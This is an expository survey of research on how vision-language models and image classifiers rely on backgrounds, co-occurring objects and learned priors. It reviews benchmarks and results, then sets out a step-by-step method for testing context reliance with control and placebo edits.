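Ordinary accuracy training can have a similar effect to consistency training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model practises on questions and is rewarded for each correct final answer, however it reached it. *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one that practised on medical text, and one that practised on medical images with questions. The study used 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and paired each question in turn with its own image, a grey image and a random image from the same benchmark.

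| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | Accuracy lost with a random image | Answers changed by a random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% |
| Practised on text | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% |
| Practised on images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% |

The version trained on images was the most accurate and changed its answers least often when the image was wrong. The gain in accuracy is weak evidence, because a follow-up on the same versions, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), found that 2.3 points on 400 questions was not statistically significant. The 8.4-point fall in changed answers is larger, at about two and a half standard errors if we treat the two samples as independent.

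Fewer changed answers could also mean less random variation, which would be an improvement. On the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, further training on images reduced changed answers from 43% to 29%, but the accuracy lost with a random image rose from 9 to 17 points, so the model depended more on having the right image. The follow-up provides clearer evidence that the text had become more important overall. Across the four benchmarks, accuracy with no image rose from 34.5% to 54.8% after this training. The model then kept 93% of its accuracy without an image, compared with 61% before.

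The benchmarks allowed models to answer many questions correctly without the right image. On PathVQA, which asks about microscope slides, the original model scored 62% with both the correct slide and a random one. The version trained on text scored higher with random slides than with the correct ones, 65% against 56%, but with 100 questions the difference could be due to chance.

Zafar and colleagues then tried rewarding image use directly. They rewarded their model, CORAL, for correct answers and added a reward half as large when its answer changed after the image was swapped for a similar one with a different correct answer. Accuracy rose significantly, from 56.5% to 63.3%, although the training and test questions came partly from the same benchmarks. But when they cut the image into patches and shuffled them, CORAL kept the same answer for 70% of questions, compared with 52% for the original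 model. The added reward did not require the new answer to be right, and learning to react to one kind of swap did not make the model more sensitive to the loss of the image in general.

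## How far backgrounds and co-occurring objects drive answers

Swapping a whole image can show that a model's answer depends on the image, but not which part matters. Researchers separate the effect of an object from that of its surroundings by pasting the object onto new backgrounds, sorting real photographs by what else they contain, or editing a single detail.

### Changing the background

The best-known early measurements used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes that *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced. Image classifiers could name the class of many photographs from the background alone. The researchers then gave each object a new background, either from a photograph of the same class (Mixed-Same) or from a photograph of a random class (Mixed-Rand), and compared accuracy:

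background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both involve cutting and pasting, so subtracting the accuracy on one from the accuracy on the other removes errors that the editing causes. If a classifier scored 95% on the original photographs, 90% on Mixed-Same and 80% on Mixed-Rand, the misleading backgrounds would account for 10 points of the loss and the editing for about 5.

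CounterAnimal is a 2024 dataset of unedited animal photographs used to test CLIP models. Its Common group shows animals against their usual backgrounds, and its Counter group against unusual ones. According to a reanalysis in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), all the CLIP models from the original CounterAnimal study were more than 5 percentage points less accurate on the Counter group than on the Common group.

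Later work disputes how much of that gap comes from backgrounds. The reanalysis used a method that isolates the animal before classifying it, which should close the gap if backgrounds alone caused it. For two of the models, the gap stayed at around 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of pixels to find which affected CLIP's predictions, and attributed the lower accuracy to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar classes. Unedited photographs avoid the artefacts of pasting, but they can differ in many ways besides the background.

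Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and pasted in objects from other classes. To measure how far a pasted object of class i was from the scene's original object, of class j, they used the vectors of weights uᵢ and uⱼ with which a trained classifier scores the two classes:

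distance = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

The distance between an object and a background was averaged over ten classifiers, after their values were put on a common scale. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, including CLIP models, and was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairs than for the most related. The decline remained after controlling for the object's size and position and for the particular background.

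The object still mattered more than the scene. On plain or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. With the object erased, six representative models named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong guesses were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object. An erased object can leave traces such as a shadow, so the scene may not explain all of these answers.

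The steady decline is an average over many scenes. Accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, which were more often streets, rooms and other human surroundings than nature. The curves also looked different when Bersch and colleagues defined distance using CLIP's text encoder or WordNet, a database of relations between words.

It is unclear whether larger models depend less on misleading cues. In *From What to How* (2025), larger CLIP models were better at ranking true pictures of a class above pictures that contained only a misleading cue. But when Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones were 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet and 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group in UrbanCars. UrbanCars shows city and country cars, and both the background and a nearby object can mislead, so a model that copes well with one misleading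 cue may still do badly on it.

### Searching for misleading objects

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds tests only the backgrounds the researcher chose. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for cues in real photographs. For each object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear near it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. Follow-up questions to GPT-4 then remove suggestions that are part of the object, such as a laptop's screen, or hard to detect, such as sunlight.

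An object detector then scores every photograph for each cue. The score is the detector's highest confidence that the cue is present, or zero if it finds nothing. SpurLens takes the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and asks the model in three wordings whether it sees the object. It does this separately for photographs with and without the object:

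recognition gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

false-report gap = P("yes" | no object, cue) − P("yes" | no object, no cue)

For each object, SpurLens keeps the cue with the largest gap, then averages these gaps over all objects. People who checked a sample of the detector's results agreed with 93% of them on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and 90% on ImageNet.

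| Model on COCO | Object present, with cue: "yes" | Object present, without cue: "yes" | Object absent, with cue: "yes" | Object absent, without cue: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

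The cues made false reports roughly 5 to 23 times as common on COCO and 10 to 26 times on a subset of ImageNet. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for a bird was a bird feeder.

Keeping only the strongest cue exaggerates the recognition gaps. If 20 cues had no effect on a model that finds the object in 90% of photographs, the largest of the 20 gaps would still average about 8 points by chance, with 100 photographs in each group. Hosseini and colleagues report that their effects are statistically significant compared with a random baseline, so chance alone does not explain the gaps, but the true gaps are probably smaller than those in the table. The false-report gaps are more reliable because rates near zero vary less between groups.

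The photographs with and without a cue may also differ in other ways. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or darker than one in a street, which would lower recognition even if the model ignored roads. Hosseini and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by deleting the image patches that covered the object. Three models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of COCO photographs with a strong cue, and in 15% to 16% of those without one. The outline of the deleted patches might reveal the object, but that would affect both groups.

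*Causal-HalBench* (2025) also altered the surrounding content, and this changed the answers of nearly all the models it tested. Some newer models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, were more susceptible than older ones that scored lower on general benchmarks. The paper attributes this to larger training sets, but these models differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion.

### Telling a model to ignore the background

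Hosseini and colleagues tried five ways of changing the prompt. The table gives the results for two of the three models they tested, on photographs from ImageNet-based collections.

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL: found the object without the cue | Qwen2-VL: false reports with the cue | LLaVA: found the object without the cue | LLaVA: false reports with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 91.9% | 9.5% | 85.2% | 12.5% |
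| Majority vote over several wordings | 92.4% | 8.6% | 86.4% | 11.0% |
| Focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds | 89.3% | 16.4% | 91.2% | 24.6% |
| Describe the picture first | 82.3% | 4.0% | 72.0% | 5.6% |
| List of possible misleading cues | 85.9% | 5.5% | 81.2% | 11.1% |
| The single strongest misleading cue | 88.9% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 9.5% |

Telling the models to avoid misleading backgrounds increased false reports, and it did the same for Llama-3.2. Asking for a description first cut false reports by more than half in these two models, but they also missed more objects. Both changes would occur if the prompt simply made the models less willing to answer "yes". Only the majority vote reduced both false reports and missed objects, and the reductions were small.

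Some of the bias may arise before the language model receives the image. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder alone and found an average recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's. However, the classifiers could have learned some of that bias from their own training photographs.

### Building questions from a model's errors

SpurLens covers only cues that a detector can find, so it leaves out others such as lighting. *MM-SPUBENCH* has nine categories of spurious correlation: background, texture and noise, co-occurring objects, relative size, colour, orientation, lighting and shadows, perspective, and shape. A model that calls any room with a microwave a kitchen is relying on a co-occurring object, and one that cannot recognise a green banana is relying on colour.

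The benchmark starts from photographs that CLIP misclassified. For most of its sources, the correct class had to rank from 4th to 40th among CLIP's guesses. For ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, it had to rank from 6th to 10th. Excluding photographs where the correct class ranked below these ranges removes those that are probably mislabelled or show too little. GPT-4V then listed features of the correct object and features that might mislead, and these became multiple-choice questions. One picture shows a boot standing by a bathroom sink next to a bottle of mouthwash. A model asked to identify the upright item wrongly chose "a container for liquids" over "a footwear object".

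This test has no matching picture without the suspected cue, so a wrong answer does not prove that the cue caused it. The boot might be hard to recognise on any background. Some categories, such as orientation and shape, concern the object's own appearance, so errors there may only mean that the model is bad at recognising the object. Yang and colleagues add that a model can pick a misleading feature as its answer and still have used the right one to identify the object.

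Their own benchmark, SpuriVerse, does include matching pictures. It began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o answered 11,225 wrongly. Yang and colleagues narrowed these down in three steps:

1. GPT-4o looked at each error and judged whether a spurious correlation could explain it. This left 1,717.
2. Two members of the research team checked the explanations and corrected the suspected cues. This left 194.
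3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. An item stayed if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue. This left 124.

In one example, the correct answer is that the weather is sunny, and the misleading cue is an open umbrella. One set of pictures shows sunny scenes with an umbrella, and the other shows sunny scenes without one.

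The third step tests causal dependence more directly than the explanations in the first two, but it uses only ten pictures per set. A model that gets 70% of pictures right with or without the cue would, by chance, show a gap of at least three pictures in the expected direction about 11% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, at least one of three such models would show such a gap about 30% of the time. The pass rate was 64%, so most of the 124 cues probably do mislead models, but some may have passed by luck.

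In 37% of SpuriVerse items, the model was misled by the most eye-catching thing in the picture, such as a figure jumping in the centre when the question was about someone sitting in the corner. This was the most common cue. Co-occurring objects came second, ahead of background scenes.

### Fifteen models on SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, the generated pictures with the cue, and 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks. Random guessing would score 40.7%, which means many of the questions must have fewer than four options.

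| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
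| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 40.2% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions. This result is less bad than it sounds, because the set includes only questions that GPT-4o got wrong. A model that gave the same answers again would score zero on its own errors, even if it were right 99% of the time elsewhere. GPT-4o scored 17.3% because its answers vary from run to run.

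The scores therefore do not measure how common shortcuts are. Neither does the share of errors that remained after filtering (124 of 11,225, or 1.1%), because GPT-4o may have missed shortcuts in its own errors and the 30-point threshold excludes weaker effects.

The selection also makes comparisons between models unfair. GPT-4o came last on the original questions, all of which it had already got wrong once, but third on the generated pictures. The generated pictures also helped decide which questions stayed, but a question could stay if the cue misled only one of the other two models and not GPT-4o. GPT-4o gained 30 points between the two sets, more than any other model. Yang and colleagues attribute the general rise to the generated pictures being simpler, but much of GPT-4o's gain probably comes from the selection.

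The other models' low scores are more informative. Random errors would not lead 14 other models to choose the same wrong options as GPT-4o, so these models probably share some of its shortcuts. But pictures that are hard for any model would also produce shared errors. Comparing the cue pictures with ordinary questions does not show which explanation is right, because the two sets differ in difficulty. It would be better to compare against accuracy on the generated pictures without the cue, which the researchers used to choose the items but left out of the table.

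### Warnings and extra training

Yang and colleagues also tested whether prompts or further training could correct the errors. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on the original questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 16.1% to 25.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stayed at 37.9% and Llama-3.2-11B's fell slightly. In a second prompt, they warned the model that the picture might contain misleading features and told it to describe them, then answer without using them.

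| Model | Original questions, no warning | Original questions, with warning | Ordinary questions, no warning | Ordinary questions, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 41.9% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 35.5% | 50.0% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 51.6% | 70.2% | 72.2% |

A model could improve on the original questions by rejecting the most obvious-looking answer, which is usually wrong there. That habit would have lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, but accuracy there barely changed, so the warning seems to have done something more useful than make the models reject obvious answers. Even with the warning, the models were still wrong about half the time.

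Further training had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues divided the 124 correlations into training, validation and test groups, so that the test covered cues the model had not been trained on. The table gives averages over five random splits, each with about 25 original questions in the test group.

| Extra training on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B: unseen correlations | Llama-3.2-11B: ordinary questions |
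|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

For Qwen, training on ordinary questions did not help with unseen correlations, so practice with the question format cannot explain the rise to 78.4%. Yang and colleagues think the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts there too.

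The models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer. That answer was wrong in every generated training picture, so avoiding it would work on unseen correlations but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The results from the mixed training set are some evidence against this, because Qwen kept most of its gain and lost only 6.7 points on ordinary questions. Training on the generated pictures both with and without the cue would be a stronger test, because always avoiding the obvious answer would then not help.

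### When the object itself is misleading

Recognizing an object can also lead a model to answer wrongly about the object's features. A model asked to count the legs of a peacock edited to have three may answer "2" because peacocks normally have two. It might be unable to count the legs, or it might be able to but answer from what it learned about peacocks in training.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested this by putting solved examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". The questions covered counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces, and the relative positions of objects. The main set had 650 pictures in which the usual answer was right and 510 in which it was wrong. The solved examples included both kinds of picture where possible and balanced the answers, so that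 a model could not gain by favouring one.

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the unusual pictures and 2.9 points on the normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unusual pictures and lost 1.6 on the normal ones. Models of roughly that size from five families all improved on the two kinds of picture combined, by 9.7 points (Qwen3-VL) to 30.3 points (Qwen3.5).

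Wang and colleagues argue that examples which only taught the answer format would have helped equally with normal and unusual pictures. But accuracy on the normal pictures was already near its maximum, so any general improvement would show up mainly on the unusual ones. The counting results are better evidence for their explanation. Both large models gained about 30 points on unusual animals and lost 6 to 7 points on normal ones, as would happen if they relied less on prior knowledge about the animal.

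In another test, Wang and colleagues gave the model no examples and blocked the image tokens that seemed to represent the animal's identity. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy by 14.2 points, more than blocking the same number of random tokens did. The animal's identity had therefore caused some of the wrong counts.

Solved examples did not reliably improve counting when the model was bad at it. On pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where knowledge of animals neither helps nor hurts, their effect varied with the number of shapes, and they sometimes made counting worse. Smaller models benefited less, and shuffling the answers in the examples changed their results little, so they may have been using the examples mainly to learn the format.

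More recent models make similar errors about missing parts. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 pictures by removing one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from an object in a real photograph. In October 2026, they asked nine models whether the missing part was visible.

| Model | Part present: correct | Part removed: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% |
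| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% |
| Three people | 100.0% | 97.6% |

A model that always answered "visible" would score 100% on the original photographs whatever they showed, so high scores on them don't prove that the models could recognise the parts, although Luo and colleagues treat them as proof. The models detected 40% to 70% of the removals, which is better evidence that their answers depended on the parts.

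The human scores are slightly inflated, because Luo and colleagues re-edited pictures that most of the annotators got wrong. But nobody selected the pictures for being hard for these models, and each person still answered far more of them correctly than the models did. Between 44% and 85% of the models' errors remained even after Luo and colleagues told the models that an object detector had not found the part and asked them to reconsider.

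The misleading cue in this benchmark is the rest of the object, since a bicycle, for example, nearly always has a handlebar. Backgrounds are not tested. Several late-2026 models still gave the answer a picture implies, even when the picture showed otherwise.

### Radiology reports

A radiology report written by a model makes many claims about one image, and it can be largely correct even if some of those claims have no visible basis. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) tested eight report-writing models on chest X-rays with boxes marking where each finding is visible. They covered some of the boxes and compared the new reports with the reports on the original X-rays.

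A shortcut can be direct or contextual. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after the tester covers the visible evidence for it. In a contextual shortcut, the model gets worse at detecting a finding when the tester covers other diseases that often accompany it, even though the finding itself remains visible.

Reliance on shortcuts varied widely by model and dataset. The models that wrote the best reports on unaltered X-rays were not always the best at basing their findings on the right region, so report quality does not reliably show whether a model used the evidence.

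Neither result is conclusive for a single X-ray. A disease can have visible effects outside its box, so the model may be right to keep reporting it. Covering part of an X-ray also makes it look unusual, which could disrupt detection elsewhere. When a finding is faint, another disease may be a good reason to suspect it. For example, an enlarged heart makes fluid around the lungs more likely.

### When context is good evidence

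The same objection applies to photographs. A brown blur in a pasture is probably a cow, and people use this kind of context too. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), people recognised objects better when they could see the full scene, even after a brief glimpse. Following the glimpse with an image designed to interrupt visual processing reduced this benefit for glimpses of 50 to 100 milliseconds, but not for those of 200 milliseconds.

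How much the background should count depends on how clear the object is. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a cow after looking at the picture are:

odds given the scene × P(what is visible | cow) / P(what is visible | no cow)

Suppose 60% of pasture photographs and 1% of beach photographs contain a cow. A blur might be twice as likely when there is a cow as when there isn't. A plain view of a cow might be 10,000 times as likely, and a clear view with no cow might be 10,000 times less likely.

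| What is visible | Probability of a cow in the pasture | Probability of a cow on the beach |
|---|---|---|
| A cow in plain view | over 99.9% | 99% |
| A blur | 75% | 2% |
| Clearly no cow | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If the possible cow is only a blur, the best answer is "cow" in the pasture and "no cow" on the beach, so changing the answer with the background is not an error. It is an error when the cow is plainly visible or clearly absent, because the background should then make almost no difference.

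*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats reliance on the background as a problem whether the evidence for the object is absent, contradicted or ambiguous. This standard is too strict when the evidence is ambiguous.

The strongest evidence of a fault comes from pictures that people find easy. In *MissingBench-Verified*, for example, people correctly reported 97.6% of the missing parts. The question is whether the part is visible, not whether the object probably has one, so the usual appearance of a bicycle does not justify a wrong answer. SpuriVerse includes similar cases, such as an umbrella in visible sunshine.

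The false reports in *SpurLens* are slightly less certain, because some photographs may contain an object that COCO's labels omit. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls for this reason. Their recognition gaps are harder to interpret, since the identity of a small or partly hidden object may be uncertain without its usual surroundings. The steady decline that Bersch and colleagues measured is also harder to interpret, because even a model that weighed all the evidence correctly would become less accurate on mismatched backgrounds if some of the pasted objects were hard to make out.

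Even when an object is blurred, a model can give the background too much weight. People often photograph a pasture because there are cows in it, so cows are probably more common in captioned pictures of pastures than in pastures generally. If a fixed farm camera records a cow in only 5% of its pictures, the same blur has a 10% chance of being a cow, not 75%. Testers should therefore compare the model's stated probabilities for uncertain pictures with how often the object is there, using pictures from the place where the model will be used.

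## How to test for reliance on background context

A tester can measure how far a model relies on the background by changing the object and the background separately and counting how often the answer changes. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the cues that might mislead the model.
2. Collect or make pictures with every combination of object and background.
3. When editing a picture, change one cue at a time.
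4. Add control edits, in which the cue does not mislead, and placebo edits, which alter pixels but no relevant content.
5. Have people check the edited pictures.
6. Calculate each effect with a confidence interval.
7. Confirm the result on unedited photographs.

### Crossing the object with the background

Suppose a tester asks a model "Is there a cow?" about 400 pictures, 100 of each of four kinds. Every cow is in plain view, so people would answer almost all the questions correctly. These are the (invented) shares of "yes" answers:

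| | Pasture | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 98% | 80% |
| No cow | 30% | 4% |

The object effect is how much a cow raises the share of "yes" answers. It is 68 points in the pasture (98 − 30) and 76 on the beach (80 − 4), or 72 on average. The background effect is how much the pasture raises that share compared with the beach. It is 18 points with a cow (98 − 80) and 26 without one (30 − 4), or 22 on average. The model relies mainly on the cow, but a pasture makes it much more likely to report a cow that isn't there.

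The interaction is the difference between the two background effects, 18 − 26 = −8 points. The pasture adds fewer points when there is a cow, partly because of a ceiling effect, since a model that already answers "yes" 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points. The log-odds scale, ln[p/(1 − p)], has no ceiling, and on it the pasture adds 2.5 with a cow and 2.3 without one. The interaction nearly disappears and changes sign on this scale, so testers should state the scale when they report an interaction.

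A consistency test on ordinary photographs would reveal almost no problem. Answers for two randomly drawn pictures of cows in pastures would match 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). Answers for two pictures of empty pastures would match only 58% of the time (0.30² + 0.70²), but a collection of cow photographs contains no empty pastures.

The model also misses 20% of the cows on the beach, possibly because it cannot make them out or because the beach biases it against reporting one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use crops to investigate this kind of error in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an object people would not expect there, and asked about the object in the full scene and in two closer views. LLaVA-1.5-13B still missed the object in about 22% of the closer views, so the wider scene cannot explain all of its errors. When a crop helps, the reason is less clear,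 because cropping removes the background and also makes the object a larger part of the picture.

*DO-Bench* includes a second question about each scene, on an object that people would expect to see but that the researchers removed. The two questions cover the two misleading combinations, like a cow on a beach and an empty pasture. But they are about different objects, so they cannot replace testing one object in all four kinds of picture.

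### Finding cues to test

A tester can list likely cues by hand or find them in annotated photographs. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) rank other objects by how strongly each is associated with a given object, measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), and call the top five that object's partners. A question about an absent object counts as misleading if the picture contains at least two of the object's partners. An example could be asking whether there is a remote control in a picture of a room with a television and a sofa but no remote.

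This method finds only cues that annotators labelled. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) searches more widely. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one element of it: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from photograph to sculpture). An image generator then edits the photograph to match the new caption. The researchers group similar edits and look for groups that strongly change the tested model's confidence.

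The search found cues that few people would have listed. ResNet-50 relied on the breed of dog to recognise a dog sled, and stopped recognising one when schnauzers replaced the huskies. Its confidence that a picture showed a seat belt depended on the type of vehicle, even though the vehicle was barely visible. The method cannot find cues that are hard to put into words, and no search can prove that it has found them all. A low score therefore shows low reliance only on the cues tested.

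Trying many cues and reporting the strongest, as SpurLens does, exaggerates that cue's effect. Testers can avoid this by using one set of pictures to choose the cue and another to measure its effect.

### Control edits

The pasture may not account for all of the 30% "yes" answers for empty pastures, because some models tend to answer "yes" to any question. To check, the tester can ask about an unrelated absent object in the same pictures, such as an umbrella. If the model answers "yes" 5% of the time, its context reliance is 30 − 5 = 25 points. If it answers "yes" 28% of the time, its context reliance is only 2 points, and most of the false reports come from its tendency to say "yes".

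Mohammad and Younis define reliance on any cue in the same way:

reliance = P(wrong answer | misleading edit) − P(wrong answer | control edit)

To measure context reliance, Mohammad and Younis start with 100 photographs that contain a given object. They erase every labelled instance of it, fill in the holes and leave the objects that usually appear with it in place. They then ask the model about the erased object and, as a control, about an unrelated object that is also absent. According to them, earlier tests with altered pictures, including *Causal-HalBench*, report each model's failure rate without subtracting a control of this kind.

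The test for reliance on text pastes in a sentence that denies a visible object, and the control is a sentence that agrees with the picture. A second version pastes on a word, like a sticker, that names an absent object, and the control word names the object that is there. The scores use the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. Counting yes/no answers instead ranked 30 models almost identically (a rank correlation of .96), so the method also works for models that return only text.

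When a test replaces the background of an image, the control is to paste the object onto another background of the same type, as *Noise or Signal* did. Mohammad and Younis used this control on Waterbirds with ten models, five CLIP-type and five that answer in text. Swapping land and water backgrounds barely changed accuracy, so strong background effects in one model or dataset may not carry over to others.

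A control question does not remove every side effect of an edit. For example, an erased cow may leave a shadow that suggests a cow but has no bearing on a control question about an umbrella. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 edited pictures. Excluding those pictures lowered average context reliance from 27.4 to 22.8 points but hardly changed the order of the models.

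### Placebo edits

A placebo edit shows how much the editing itself changes a model's answer. As their placebo, Mohammad and Younis repainted patches of background that were as large as the objects but contained no labelled object. On two models, this changed the log-odds of a "yes" answer by 0.32 to 0.41, about a tenth of the 2.8 to 3.8 change from erasing the object.

Both models were small, with at most 2 billion parameters, so a tester should measure the placebo effect on the model being tested. Repainting a patch of plain background may also be easier than filling the hole left by a removed object, in which case the placebo underestimates the effect of editing.

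Tests of models that write descriptions need a similar baseline. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, sampled five one-sentence descriptions of each picture before and after removing an object, and measured how far their meaning changed. A model's descriptions vary even when the picture is unchanged, so an object matters only if removing it changes the descriptions by more than this normal variation. The variation is less of a problem in their study, which mainly compares objects with one another.

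### Checking the edited pictures

People who check edited images need to confirm that the intended change was made and that nothing else relevant changed. Wen and colleagues had two people check each edit, but only for whether the object was gone, and reviewed every picture that either person flagged. In one picture, the image editor had removed a television and the pink light around it on the wall, so the edit changed two cues at once.

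To see whether such changes affected their findings, Wen and colleagues measured the changes outside the target area. They also remade all 1,306 edited pictures with a second, very different program and retested all 19 models, and their main results held. A second editor is a good check because two unrelated programs are unlikely to leave the same traces.

Software can run some of the checks on edited images. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires an edit to change the target area enough and to change very little outside it. A strict limit on outside changes could reject good edits, because removing a cow should also remove its shadow, which may fall outside the target area.

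Editing errors can explain much of a drop in accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.0% on pictures edited by *LANCE*. When people rated a sample of 50 edited pictures, the original label no longer fitted about 5% of them. If the same was true of the whole set, and ResNet-50 had been right about the original versions of those pictures as often as usual, these errors could explain about 4 of the 6 percentage points lost. Background edits affected the models most, but they also got the lowest ratings for success, partly because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

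Some edits changed more of the image than the new caption specified. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. If accuracy drops after such an edit, we can't tell from the drop alone which change caused it.

Generated pictures may also look unnatural in ways that affect a model. To test for this, Prabhu and colleagues passed the original photographs through the generator without changing the captions. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at 79.9%, and the accuracy of the other three models changed by less than half a point. Regeneration alone therefore had little effect on accuracy, but a heavy edit may leave artefacts that a faithful copy does not.

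Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, show that repainting a large area of a picture can change how a model captions it. They masked the centre of each picture, filled it in with versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and compared captions of the original and repainted pictures. The repainted pictures looked plausible, but a man became a woman in one caption and a plane became a truck in another. These changes are not necessarily captioning errors, because some of the captions may correctly describe the repainted picture. But an edit that changes the correct answer damages a test as much as one that confuses the model.

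### Editing twice

When edits have unavoidable side effects, a tester can try to make those effects the same on both sides of the comparison. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) does this with text to estimate how much one attribute of a language model's answer affects the score it gets from a reward model, a model that scores such answers. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to change that attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. *RATE* compares the two rewrites with each other and leaves out the original.

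To test the method, Reber and colleagues used an attribute with no real effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o changed the opening of a review, it also corrected the typos, although it was told to change nothing else. One review scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, but the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly biased.

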